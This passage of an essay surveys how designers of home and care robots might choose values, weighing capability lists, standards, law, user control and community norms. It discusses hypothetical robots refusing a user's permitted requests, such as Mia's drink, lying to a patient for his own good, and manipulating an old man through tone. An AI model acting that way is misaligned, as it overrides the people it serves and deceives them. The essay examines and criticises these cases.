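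A list of opportunities leaves people more freedom than a list of ways to live. ElliQ's prompts favour an old age in which people go out, keep fit and stay in touch, while Nussbaum's list requires only that people be able to do these things. A widower who spends the morning with his late wife's letters has everything on Nussbaum's list, provided he could have gone to the café or rung his sister instead. A nun may still have the capability to do many of the things that other people value and she has given up. The list also includes being able to form one's own conception of the good.

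Designers who want to offer an opportunity may still be tempted to push people into taking it. Jacobs accepts persuasion by technology only if it doesn't block or seriously burden other options, people know that it is influencing them and how, and it serves their interests and fits their own goals. A reminder would meet these conditions if the bus driver understood it, could turn it off and wanted to walk better. A robot that sulked until he stood up would not, especially if he didn't realise that the sulking was meant to influence him.

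Critics still call the list imposed. Some argue that it should come from a democratic process, and that a philosopher who writes it bypasses the people it will apply to. Others doubt that any philosopher could know what matters to everyone. Nussbaum answers that she kept the items abstract so that citizens could work out what each one requires locally, and that the list remains open to revision. Jacobs also takes up the political philosopher Rutger Claassen's suggestion that theorists should act as "philosopher-investigators", who learn from public debate and social research. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did something like this when they used Nussbaum's list as the basis for in-depth interviews and then altered it in response.

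This makes the list better informed but only partly meets the objection. Claassen holds that philosophers keep the right to construct their theories as they think best, since a group can be mistaken about what morality demands. People can therefore influence the list but not vote on it. Critics who want people to have more say often prefer Amartya Sen's version of the approach, which leaves the choice of capabilities to public reasoning.

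The list also gives limited help when capabilities conflict. In Jacobs's example, encrypting a therapy chatbot's conversations would let people confide in it, but health professionals could then not step in during a crisis. Nussbaum refuses to trade one capability against another. She says that when people can't have them all, what to do next is a practical question. Jacobs looks for a design that avoids the choice, such as keeping the encryption and adding a panic button that calls a professional. This is sensible, and a similar button could save the bus driver from being filmed all day in case he falls.

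Some conflicts have no such solution. A robot can't both leave him alone all afternoon and get him to exercise that afternoon, and both he and his physiotherapist could cite the capability of health to support their side. If health means the absence of disease or injury, his weak legs are a problem to correct. If it means being able to pursue one's vital goals, and his goals are to listen to the radio and live quietly, he may be healthy enough already. Jacobs recognises that stakeholders can interpret the same capability in conflicting ways and advises designers to specify it again with them, which brings them close to the disagreement that the list was meant to help with.

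### Care robots and the United Nations' goals

The PHAROS study takes its values from institutions rather than a single philosopher, and sorts them into three groups. The robot should promote the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals as far as it can. It should respect four principles from a European Commission expert group: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (people can understand the system and hold someone accountable for it). It should also take account of values particular to its setting, such as a patient's emotional attachment to the robot.

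The study builds on the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe's earlier method for care robots, whose values come from the ethics of care. Someone designing PHAROS could therefore start from any of several lists:

| Starting list | What the designer of an exercise robot would ask | What the list leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Van Wynsberghe's care values: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness | Does the robot notice what the patient needs, and can the patient guide the care? | What the robot does to the wider health system |
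| UN goals, here mainly the goal of healthy lives and well-being at all ages | Does it help more people get good, affordable care? | How hard to push a particular patient |
| European expert group's principles | Does it avoid harm, and can the patient understand and overrule it? | Which good things to promote |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Who can't turn it into a real opportunity? | What to do when capabilities conflict |

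The UN goals can more plausibly be called an agreement than Nussbaum's list, because governments adopted them, but they did so as aims for whole countries. Universal health coverage, one of the targets the study cites, is a good reason to make PHAROS affordable, but it doesn't justify making it persistent.

The study also connects the robot to "active ageing", the ideal of an old age full of physical and social activity. This ideal is narrower than the goal of healthy lives at all ages, which nearly every government accepts. Designers who move from the goal to the ideal in a design document without noticing can make one particular view of old age seem just as widely accepted. Treating the European principles as limits helps a little, since respect for autonomy would restrain a robot that pushed the ideal too hard.

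### Ethical theories as a search tool

Bednar and Spiekermann tested whether ethical theory could help designers notice values. Their participants were 71 master's students in information systems with training in business and engineering. Twenty-four studied a fictitious smart teddy bear for children, and 12 studied a fictitious app for bicycle couriers. The other 35 studied a real start-up's platform for seeing doctors online, mostly working in pairs.

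After about six hours of teaching on three theories, the students applied each in turn to their product. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, so the students listed the benefits and harms of the product if it were widely used. Virtue ethics concerns character, so they asked what virtues or vices the product might encourage. Deontology concerns duty, so they asked which of their own principles the product would support or undermine, counting only those they would want as universal laws. They produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues.

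| Theory | Ideas about values or virtues | Different values found | Largest share of the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 583 | 78 | Instrumental values, such as efficiency (47.3%) |
| Virtue ethics | 386 | 79 | Virtues, such as patience (66.3%) |
| Deontology | 295 | 74 | Intrinsic values, such as equality (56.9%) |

With each theory, students found things they tended to miss with the others. Using virtue ethics, they noticed that the teddy bear's politeness might make children kinder and that its constant company might make them less brave. The virtue-ethical analysis included 44 of the 47 virtues found in the whole study. Across all three theories, the students found 113 values. Bednar and Spiekermann compared these with 11 themes from an earlier review of 84 sets of AI guidelines. For every product, the students had covered nearly all of the themes and found a good deal more.

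The students had blind spots too. About half of their ideas concerned the good of individuals, and only 10.5% concerned purely social values. Just one value, raised for the courier app, related to the natural environment. Bednar and Spiekermann suggest that students from a more collectivist culture, or students using Confucian or Buddhist ethics, might have produced different results. Privacy and health came up often, perhaps because the students had heard so much about them. If so, designers who use an ethical theory are still influenced by the concerns of their own time and place.

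Since every student used all three theories, the experiment can't show how many of the values they would have found without any theory. Students also always used deontology last, so fatigue may partly explain its low count. However, a pilot study in which different people used different theories produced the same ranking, which makes fatigue a less likely explanation.

Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that designers should choose their theories consciously and use several, instead of leaving the choice to personal preference. Using several theories helps designers identify more concerns, but it may make ranking them harder. The team developing the teddy bear has to weigh a child's courage against kindness and privacy, and the three theories could lead to three different answers.

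### Rules that companies write

Companies that build robots with general-purpose AI models need rules that a model can apply to situations nobody foresaw. One approach is to give the robot a constitution, a set of written rules in ordinary language. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write such rules. They used pictures of real places and hospitals' injury reports to generate dangerous or undesirable situations, then derived rules from these. They also amended rules automatically to make them less crude. A hypothetical rule such as "keep knives away from children" might become "keep knives away from children unless an adult is teaching them to cook".

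The researchers then tested the constitutions on the ASIMOV Benchmark, which contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. With the best generated constitution, the model gave the desired answer 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with human-written rules. The constitutions on the project's website include some that a model generated from what it recalled of science fiction. According to the site, all of them are for research only, not for deployed robots.

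Sermanet and colleagues argue that written rules are a good way to govern robots because people can read and change them. This is an advantage over a ranking buried in a trained model, but the company's engineers are best placed to change the rules, and residents can read them only if the company publishes them. The source material for the rules also favours some values over others. Hospitals record burns and falls, but not a spoiled afternoon or a keepsake thrown out with the rubbish. A constitution derived mainly from injuries will probably protect people from physical harm but offer little guidance when safety conflicts with something hospitals don't record.

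Google DeepMind uses the benchmark in developing its own robot models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection: reasoning about whether an action is safe, respectful conversation, and lower-level systems that prevent collisions, alongside existing international safety standards. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents an updated test that includes limits for a particular robot's body, such as a 20-kilogram lifting limit for a humanoid. Such limits have little to do with anyone's view of a good life.

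Even for physical safety, a company's own test is a limited form of approval. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, reports that the models in the updated test handled written descriptions of danger better than video, and that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Google added a further test, for robots acting as agents, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* considers such testing necessary but notes that it does not certify the whole robot or establish what the robot may do at a given site. Even if a model passed every question about lifting, a hospital would still have to decide whether it wants the robot on a ward at night.

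### Standards and laws

Official standards for ethical design mostly avoid telling engineers which values to hold. IEEE 7000, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, sets out a process. A team describes where people will use a system and identifies stakeholders' values with the help of several ethical theories. It must then rank those values and record the result, before turning them into requirements that it can trace and check. Because the standard does not supply the ranking, a firm could follow it carefully and still build a robot that puts order ahead of privacy.

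BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, takes its approach from safety engineering. Under the guide, engineers look for ethical hazards in the same way they look for physical ones, such as a trapped finger. The ethical hazards include deception, loss of privacy, addiction to a robot, and a lack of respect for cultural diversity and pluralism. The guide thus treats imposing one culture's ways as a possible harm. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

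The European Union's AI Act binds companies. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, if significant harm is likely.

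Because the ban requires significant harm, it leaves out much paternalistic manipulation. Suppose the bus driver's robot gets him to do his exercises every day by using the disappointed tone that it has learned works on him. His legs grow stronger and he falls less. The robot has manipulated him, but a court might struggle to find significant harm, so the ban may not apply. It is much more likely to apply if the robot uses the same tone to sell him things he can't afford.

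Other public rules prescribe values directly. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) report in *Positive Alignment* that Chinese law requires generative AI and recommendation systems to align with core socialist values, which the Communist Party sets. The twelve official values include patriotism, harmony and dedication to one's work, as well as freedom and equality. Researchers in China have built tests and collections of rules to help developers comply. The requirement would presumably also cover a companion robot that used a generative model to talk. If an old man told such a robot that he had wasted his life at the factory, the official values might influence its answer.

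*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) proposes building the law into a robot's planning. The robot predicts the effects of its next movement, checks them against legal rules written in a formal logic, and rejects illegal movements before making them. The logic is "defeasible", meaning a rule can give way to an exception. A person can break a minor rule in an emergency and explain afterwards, but a robot that can't act illegally needs somebody to have written the exception beforehand. The proposal treats robot law as something people will have to keep revising.

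As a rough test, a rule guards against harm if a robot could comply with it by staying switched off, and promotes a way of life if it could not. A switched-off robot complies with rules against deceiving people, manipulating them or lifting more than 20 kilograms, but not with rules to promote active ageing or patriotism. Rules against harm leave people to pursue whatever they like within limits, so they are easier to justify to people with different views of the good life.

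The test has exceptions. Almost everyone would accept a duty to call an ambulance, even though it requires the robot to act. A definition of harm can also impose a view of how to live. If a government counted being alone all day as a harm, a rule that robots must prevent harm would require them to interrupt people who prefer solitude. A strict rule against trip hazards would require a robot to remove the elderly woman's rug from her hallway. Nearly everyone counts physical injury as a harm, but there is less agreement about how much risk a person may take to keep a rug.

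### A fixed minimum with pluralism above it

Two papers from 2026 examine how to fix some values for everyone and let the rest vary. Both are about AI in general, but their arguments also apply to robots that run on the same kinds of model.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should not train AI to match people's preferences, whether averaged or sorted by culture. They say many widespread preferences are bad, and cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly and that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. An AI that faithfully reflected local opinion would have to accept physical punishment of children in many places.

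They propose minimum standards that no local preference can override: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Lawfulness here mainly means that AI should not help people bribe, cheat or escape rules that apply to everyone. Beyond these standards, they want AI to vary widely. It should adapt its language, manners, holidays and assumptions about diet to the people it serves, and also its advice on questions where reasonable people differ, such as whether parents should rely on their children in old age. For a home robot, this would let each household decide about shared dinners, tidiness and how to treat guests.

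The parts of the floor do not work like the weights in a weighted sum. Kazeev and Phan make competence the objective and the other three constraints:

choose the most competent action, from among those that are accurate, honest and lawful

A robot should not lie to someone, even to make him more competent. Suppose the bus driver's balance hasn't improved, but telling him it has would keep him exercising and spare him a broken hip. A robot designed only to get results would learn to tell this lie. Kazeev and Phan rule out such lies. They compare a paternalistic AI, which deceives people for their own good, to a flattering one, which deceives them to win their approval. The robot could still choose what to emphasise, perhaps that he has exercised for ten minutes every day this week.

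Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI developers should aim at human flourishing as well as preventing harm, because a system can obey every rule against harm and still leave people no better off. They recognise that this aim could easily turn into paternalism, so they propose that people and communities decide for themselves what flourishing means and authorise the system to help them towards it. They prefer many centres of oversight to a single company or state, but leave open who has the standing to define flourishing when these centres disagree.

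They also set a minimum, though a looser one. They suggest that organisations could base their systems on values that recur in many cultures, such as bodily and psychological safety, relationships, and the ability to act for oneself and make sense of one's life. They add that the chosen values should at least not rule out liberty and pluralism. The two papers are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and differ mostly over whether AI should actively promote good lives and how to defend the minimum to someone who rejects it.

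Kazeev and Phan acknowledge the obvious objection that the minimum is itself cultural, since accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness look like Western values from after the Enlightenment, presented as if they came from nowhere. They concede that any defence they give comes from within a tradition. But they argue that each part of the minimum can be checked against something other than opinion. Accuracy can be checked against reality, the competence of advice against its results, and honesty against what the system itself represents as true. No such check exists for claims about the proper roles of men and women. They also argue that almost any plan in life depends on accurate information and predictable rules, much as Rawls thought that everyone needs his primary goods.

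Laukkonen and colleagues go further, conceding that some cultures explicitly reject even agency, free thought and physical safety as leading values, that nobody can align an AI from a "view from nowhere", and that any choice will seem harmful to many people. They accept that they have a standpoint of their own, and would distribute control so that no single standpoint prevails everywhere.

Kazeev and Phan's reply works best for accuracy, because a robot that misreads a medicine label is wrong in every culture. The reply works less well for honesty, because a test of whether a robot is honest can't show that honesty should always come first. Li and colleagues' Chinese respondents rated tact above honesty when a robot judged an outfit. A robot that met Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard could be tactful by praising the colour and keeping quiet about the fit. If its owner asked directly, it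 could decline to answer, but it couldn't tell the small lie that a kind friend might. Some households would consider that a fault, and no external benchmark shows that they are mistaken.

It is also unclear how much the floor excludes. A family might want its robot to serve the men first at dinner. The robot can do this competently and honestly, and no law forbids it. By Kazeev and Phan's criterion, the custom seems to be a difference that an AI should accommodate. Yet they also name gender roles among the values they want to keep out of AI. If they want the robot to refuse, they need a commitment to equality in the floor, and equality has no external benchmark of the kind they rely on. Nussbaum's list would at least give the women in the family something to appeal to, though it is more openly a moral view.

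Honesty and competence are also not a sufficient minimum for a robot used around bystanders. An honest, competent robot could still film a visitor, and the law on such filming varies from place to place. An adequate minimum would have to include bodily safety and some privacy for people who never chose the robot. These are easier to defend across cultures than most values, but only in general terms, since people disagree about what counts as an intrusion.

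Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with the reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They think existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes can handle this without a new institution. A researcher who disagrees with a benchmark can publish a better one, but a patient on a ward with a robot would have trouble finding out whom to contact.

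## Letting the user decide

The most direct way to avoid imposing a view of the good life on people is to let them choose for themselves. A retired bus driver who wants to spend his afternoons listening to the radio can tell his robot so, even if philosophers, regulators or other people like him would choose differently.

The case for letting the user decide rests mainly on autonomy. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2017) describes autonomy as the capacity to make choices and live as one chooses. People are entitled to run their own lives, above all in their own homes, so a robot there should serve the resident's view of how to live. This applies even when residents judge badly. The bus driver may be wrong about what makes an afternoon worthwhile, but he is still entitled to spend it his way, just as he is entitled to vote for a bad candidate.

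People also tend to know their own tastes better than a design team does, but that advantage may shrink as a robot learns about them. Even then, the bus driver would be entitled to choose, but only in matters that are his to decide.

### Which choices to hand over

A robot makes too many choices to ask the user about each one. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (Millar, 2016) gives designers a way to identify the ones the user should make. Millar focuses on hard cases, in which each option is better in some ways and none is better overall. Millar considers it paternalistic to design a robot that settles such a case without asking the person who has to live with the result. Until well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly made even end-of-life decisions for their patients. The medical profession has since rejected that practice, and Millar sees little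 reason to let engineers make hard choices for users.

Users do not need to approve every detail. A patient who has agreed to a course of treatment lets the nurse choose among suitable drugs, but the nurse must ask again if the treatment changes.

The tool is a 12-part form, which Millar fills in for an imaginary patient. Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who lives alone, has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a care robot, C-bot, so she can leave hospital early. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol, and one afternoon it refuses to bring her another drink.

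The design team identifies the feature responsible, then lists the designers' interests (including their legal liability), the harms and benefits to Mia, and the interests of others such as her doctors. It also asks what people would do in the robot's place. For example, a nurse at home would advise Mia to drink less but would not normally ration her drinks. Finally, the team chooses one of four levels of user control. At the first and lowest level, designers or other experts decide how the feature behaves and tell the user little about it. At the second, they still decide but explain it fully. At the third, the user sets it in consultation with experts. At the fourth, the user can set or override it alone.

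Millar concludes that either of the top two levels would be acceptable for Mia. To protect the manufacturer, C-bot could first give her a task about as demanding as getting up to fetch a drink, and refuse to bring her one if she failed.

Millar's reason for giving less weight to the risk of another injury, that Mia could hurt herself while drunk with or without C-bot, is doubtful. With a broken pelvis and no robot, she could hardly have reached the bottle. Her addiction also makes it harder to treat each request as her considered view of how to live. She might choose a strict limit in the morning and hate it by evening. Setting the limit with a nurse would at least let her decide, while sober, whether she wants to be able to raise it later.

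Millar presents Mia's case as an illustration and says that roboticists and ethicists still need to validate the tool in real design work. Another team might reach a different answer, partly because local customs differ.

### What older people and their carers wanted

Draper and Sorell studied what people think a robot should do when its user and other people disagree. Their research was part of ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a companion robot for older people who live alone and are becoming frail. The team held 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers such as relatives, and 38 paid carers (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*). Each group discussed four invented residents.

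| Resident | What others want from the robot | What the resident wants | How participants tended to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie, 78, has leg ulcers | To keep prompting her to walk | To stay in her chair | Prompts are acceptable, but force is not |
| Frank, 89, has one friend to talk to about fishing | To steer him to an online fishing forum | To make no new friends | Coax him to try it, then respect his answer |
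| Nina, 70, has been rude since her stroke | To withhold help until she says "please" | To get help however she asks | Divided, with Dutch older people keener on manners |
| Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays online poker | To report every fall and block the poker site | To get up by himself and spend his own money | Call someone if he stays down; his money is his own, though some would limit his losses |

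Participants usually put autonomy first, but they looked for a compromise before deciding whose wishes should prevail. If there was none, older people tended to think that the resident's should. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in, while paid carers spoke of negotiation and were less ready to concede. One paid carer in the UK would have told Louis that the carers could not keep supporting him at home unless he accepted fall alerts.

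Falls were the main exception to putting autonomy first. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help even if Louis objected, though he could choose whom it called. Most would give him time to get up first, and a Dutch carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. The groups did not agree on exactly when the robot should override his wishes.

Many participants doubted that a robot could negotiate and assumed that a person would do it. One older participant in France suggested persuading Frank covertly, by showing him the forum while pretending to have pressed the wrong button. This is hard to reconcile with respecting his choice, since the trick works only if he doesn't know about it.

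Participants also settled disputes by imagining that the resident had agreed beforehand to what the robot would do. Draper and Sorell turn this idea into a procedure. The provider explains what the robot can do, asks which functions would be useful, and tells the resident how to refuse or withdraw cooperation. There may be a trial with the robot and another without it. The resident can normally stop particular people from seeing the robot's data. If the resident repeatedly ignores the agreement, the provider arranges an interview about whether to remove the robot. They might find in the interview that the agreement was at fault.

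Such an agreement carries less weight if the alternative is bad enough. One older British participant thought Marie should pay some attention to the robot, but assumed that nobody had told her to accept it or go into care. An informal carer at the same site wanted residents to sign a statement that they accepted the robot instead of going into a care home. Louis might sign it to avoid the care home without meaningfully agreeing to be watched.

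The study is better evidence of how people reason about these conflicts than of how common each view is. Draper and Sorell had already argued that autonomy should come first, and they wrote the scenarios around six values they had chosen. They acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. The responses about safety are more informative, because participants felt more strongly about it than the researchers had expected. Participants were also judging stories, and someone who has lived with a robot for six months might be less patient with its prompts.

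### The limits of a settings menu

Under the groups' compromise, Louis can adjust the fall alert but cannot turn it off. A robot's designers set limits like this for every user. Mia can change her drinking limit only if engineers have made it adjustable. Similarly, people who designed characters for the Furhat robot head could choose its face but could not shorten its gaze. A British participant in the focus groups suggested asking the resident how the robot should speak to her and then programming it that way. That would improve the wording of its prompts, but it wouldn't reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to question. A setting may also have little effect, as household AI models mostly failed to follow a requested value when it conflicted with their default.

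Many users will keep a robot's defaults, as employees tend to do when their employer enrols them in a pension scheme. They are probably least likely to change defaults whose effects they can't see. An owner whose robot starts vacuuming at six in the morning has a good reason to look for the setting, but an owner whose robot uploads video may not know it is happening. A conversation before the robot arrives, as Draper and Sorell propose, would at least bring some of these less visible defaults to users' attention.

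Living with a robot may also change what people want from it. Some participants worried that if a robot fetched everything, its user would become unable to fetch things and need more care. Draper and Sorell describe a similar problem with medicine. A robot that announces every dose may teach a woman to rely on the announcement, while one that speaks only when she has forgotten gives her a chance to remember. But the second robot must monitor whether she takes her tablets, which reduces her privacy. These concerns are plausible, though the study didn't measure anyone's abilities over time. Someone who no longer goes to the kitchen may also stop wanting to, much as the woman who rolled up her rug might come to prefer a bare hallway. Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to limited options an adaptive preference.

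A robot that always agrees can also narrow a person's life. If it never mentioned the forum again after Frank first refused, he would have nobody to talk to about fishing once his friend died. Participants generally favoured coaxing people to stay in touch with others, but they also distinguished being alone from being lonely. One knew three people in their nineties, two outgoing and one who would not go out, and said they had been like that all their lives. The robot might reasonably raise the forum again when something changes, such as when Frank's friend goes into hospital. The discussions show what participants would want for Frank, but not whether he would be happier if he joined.

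The way a robot disagrees matters too. Draper and Sorell object to a robot cheerfully saying "let's do it together", which treats a refusal as timidity or stubbornness. If a man dislikes walking in the rain, offering to get wet with him doesn't address his reason. A robot that asked why he refused could drop the subject or suggest going after lunch.

### Who the user is

ACCOMPANY's robot was for people living alone, and Draper and Sorell did not consider homes with several users. But even a robot for one person may have to follow other people's wishes too. Suppose a daughter buys a robot for her father. He lives with it, a nurse relies on its record of his tablets, and its camera films a friend who comes to play cards. Each of them has some claim to decide what it does.

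LaCroix (2026) describes the general form of this difficulty in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent, as a shareholder does to a manager. LaCroix applies the idea to AI systems and argues that a system can be well aligned with one principal's values and badly aligned with another's. Whether the father's robot is aligned therefore depends on whose values are meant.

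LaCroix distinguishes three sources of misalignment, and fixing one does not fix the others. The robot's objective may be a poor stand-in for what people want. If the daughter asks for fewer falls, the robot could achieve that by keeping her father in his chair. People may also lack information, as when he can't tell what the robot sends her. Finally, the people the robot acts for may disagree. Even if it pursued exactly the goal she had in mind and showed him everything it did, she might want an alert for every fall while he wanted none.

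LaCroix expects such conflicts to grow as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. This rests on a structural argument rather than measurements, but it fits the home fairly well. A family would find less to disagree about in a pill dispenser than in a humanoid that also cleans, films and answers the door. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance as well as engineering, meaning who sets the objective, who can inspect the system, and who can contest what it does.

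People asked to design a home robot tend to put an owner in charge. For *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme held focus groups with 17 people aged 15 to 29 from northern Italy. Nine of the 12 robots the participants designed had an owner or administrator in charge, and four had permissions for other users. When orders conflicted, two groups wanted the robot to infer whom to obey from the family hierarchy, and two wanted it to freeze.

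Each of these arrangements favours someone. The administrator may just be whoever set up the account, probably the daughter in this case. A robot that infers the family hierarchy preserves whatever power people already have over one another, and one that freezes favours anyone who wants nothing done.

One participant had the better idea of having the robot ask people for their reasons. In the example, one person tells it to clear the table and another tells it not to, because he wants another glass of water. Asking works well when people don't know each other's reasons, but it helps less when they already do, as with a father and daughter who have argued about fall alerts for a year.

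Giving different people control over different matters seems more promising than choosing one user. Paying for the robot does not entitle the daughter to decide how her father spends his afternoons, just as buying him a coat would not entitle her to decide when he wears it. But if she has to drive over when he falls, she has a fair claim to a say in the alerts. Draper and Sorell hold that informal carers' interests should count in negotiations about the robot, though their participants limited this to interests connected with the carers' role. Participants were fairly comfortable with health professionals seeing medical data, but less so with relatives.

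If the father can switch off the monitoring, a carer who treats him badly could pressure him to do so. Draper and Sorell discuss this risk and suggest that the resident might be able to interrupt monitoring for short, clearly defined periods. They think that recording paid carers to check the quality of care would not violate the carers' privacy, though one Dutch carer feared having a machine in the house that someone could program to act against them. The card-playing friend is not a paid carer, and the father's consent does not cover visitors.

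### Personal settings in self-driving cars

Abbo and Belpaeme warn roboticists against fixating on dramatic moral dilemmas, as they think happened with self-driving cars. The debate about those cars is still useful here because it includes a precise argument against letting every user choose.

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control that lets the passenger of a self-driving car choose how it acts in a crash where someone is bound to die. The altruistic setting puts other people's lives before the passenger's, the impartial one counts all lives equally, and the egoistic one puts the passenger first. Part of their reasoning for leaving the choice to the person at risk is legal. A driver who saves his own life at someone else's expense may be able to plead necessity, but a programmer who makes the same choice is in no danger and may have no such defence.

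Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version. The passenger divides a weight of 1 between his own life and another person's, and the car compares

expected loss = weight of the life at risk × probability of death

Suppose the passenger gives his own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing him, and driving on has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian. The expected losses are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for driving on, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, the expected loss from driving on would fall to 0.28 and the car would drive on, though with equal weights it would still swerve. A passenger who gave his own life a weight of 0.95 would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to spare himself a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this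 would be legal. They want the law to limit how selfish a setting can be, and insurers to charge more for selfish ones.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that the state should impose one setting on everyone. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the rule they propose: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Pan's slides on their argument, *Autonomous cars* (2022), give their example. Three people are travelling in two cars, and each is equally likely to be the one travelling alone. The people in one car must die. One person dies if both cars minimise deaths, compared with an expected 1.5 if each car protects its own passengers.

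The table shows the risk to one traveller, Johanna, if such a crash happens and each car is equally likely to be the one that has to choose.

| | The others minimise deaths | The others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna's setting makes a difference only when she is alone and her car has to choose, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. When she shares a car, both settings protect the two people in it. Choosing the selfish setting lowers her risk by 1/6 whatever the others do, but it adds 1/6 to the risk of each of the other two, because they both die in the case where she is saved. If all three choose the selfish setting, each person's own choice lowers their risk by 1/6, but the other two choices raise it by 2/6, so everyone's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's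 dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by being selfish, but everyone does worse if all are selfish than if none are.

The conclusion depends on Johanna being as likely as anyone else to travel alone. Someone who always drives alone would die in every such crash under the mandatory rule, but in only half of them if everyone were selfish. A shared rule may still be fairer or save more lives, but it isn't in that driver's interest.

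Contissa and colleagues also raise a practical objection to a mandatory rule. They cite surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in ones that protect their passengers. If such a rule put people off self-driving cars, they would lose the cars' other safety benefits, and more people could die overall. However, Krügel reports a representative German survey in which participants accepted some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. People may therefore be less tempted by selfish settings when the choice involves ordinary risks rather than certain death.

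Bracanović rejects both settings. The selfish one uses other people merely as means to the passenger's survival, while the mandatory one takes a moral decision away from the passenger and still sacrifices some people for others. He would build cars with no rules for choosing between lives. According to Krügel's paper, a self-driving car also distributes risk in regular traffic, so leaving out such rules may not avoid the problem. A car that leaves a cyclist more room may have to move closer to oncoming traffic, and someone has to program how far it moves.

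### Which home settings need a common rule

Unlike in Johanna's problem, one household's choices about its robot usually don't make other households worse off. One family can have its robot hold dinner until eight while another has it serve people as they come in. The same is true of tidiness, the robot's voice and Louis's poker. Disagreements within a household can be serious, but they usually differ from Johanna's problem too. If a grandmother wants the floor cleaned at six and her grandson wants to sleep, a fixed rule just means that one of them loses.

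Letting each user decide can leave everyone worse off when a setting helps its owner mainly by making things worse for others who face the same choice. Suppose the robots in a block of sheltered flats report falls to one call centre. Each family has a reason to choose the most sensitive alert setting, in case it brings help a few minutes sooner. If they all do, the staff spend the night answering calls about people who are already back on their feet, and someone with a broken hip waits longer. Every family might be better off if the robots waited a few minutes before calling, unless the resident asked for help.

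Robots in a shared corridor raise a similar problem. An owner in a hurry would like a robot that never gives way, but two such robots can block the lift for everyone.

A household gains a little security if its robot records everyone who comes in, but if other households do the same, its members lose some privacy whenever they visit. People who often visit one another might all prefer a rule that robots stop recording when a guest arrives. Someone who can no longer leave home would lose the security under that rule without gaining any privacy, so the rule would need a justification other than their own benefit, such as their visitors' right not to be filmed.

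## Copying a community's norms or following its majority

Care home residents need common rules for robots, as do neighbours whose robots share a corridor or a call centre. Both groups already have many rules, mostly unwritten. If residents knock before entering one another's rooms and speak quietly after lunch, a robot could learn both habits even if its designers had thought of neither. It would then follow the people around it rather than an expert's list or one owner's wishes.

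### How a robot learns norms

A robot could learn about knocking in several ways. It could watch people at bedroom doors and copy what most of them do. The manufacturer could survey the residents and list approved behaviour. Residents could correct the robot when it walks in unannounced. Engineers could train it on text that shows approved conduct. In one version, they train a model on examples of good and bad behaviour, such as those in children's stories, and use that model to bias the robot's learning towards good behaviour.

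These methods can produce different results. A robot that watches people learns what they do, while a survey records what they say they approve of. Corrections come only from people who mind enough to speak up, so a shy resident who hates being walked in on might say so in a survey but never correct the robot. A story reflects what its author approved of at the time.

Copying a community's norms makes a robot easier for its members to predict and less likely to startle or offend them. But Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, object that many roboticists equate following norms with good conduct. People may follow a norm while disliking it or thinking it wrong.

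### Seven troubles

The first problem with copying a community's norms is norm bias, which arises because people easily mistake their own group's norms for everyone's. Coggins and Steinert imagine a company in western Europe that asks local service workers how a receptionist robot should behave. The workers expect visitors to uncover their faces indoors, so the robot politely asks everyone to remove scarves and sunglasses, including a Muslim woman who covers her face for religious reasons. Training on text doesn't avoid the problem. Williams warns in *Voice in the Machine* that robots that use language can perpetuate the norms and stereotypes of dominant groups.

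If a few selected people choose the norms, the result can also be paternalism. A company might build a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, so users must follow a standard of speech they never chose. A clearer example is a robot nurse that orders patients to diet without consulting them.

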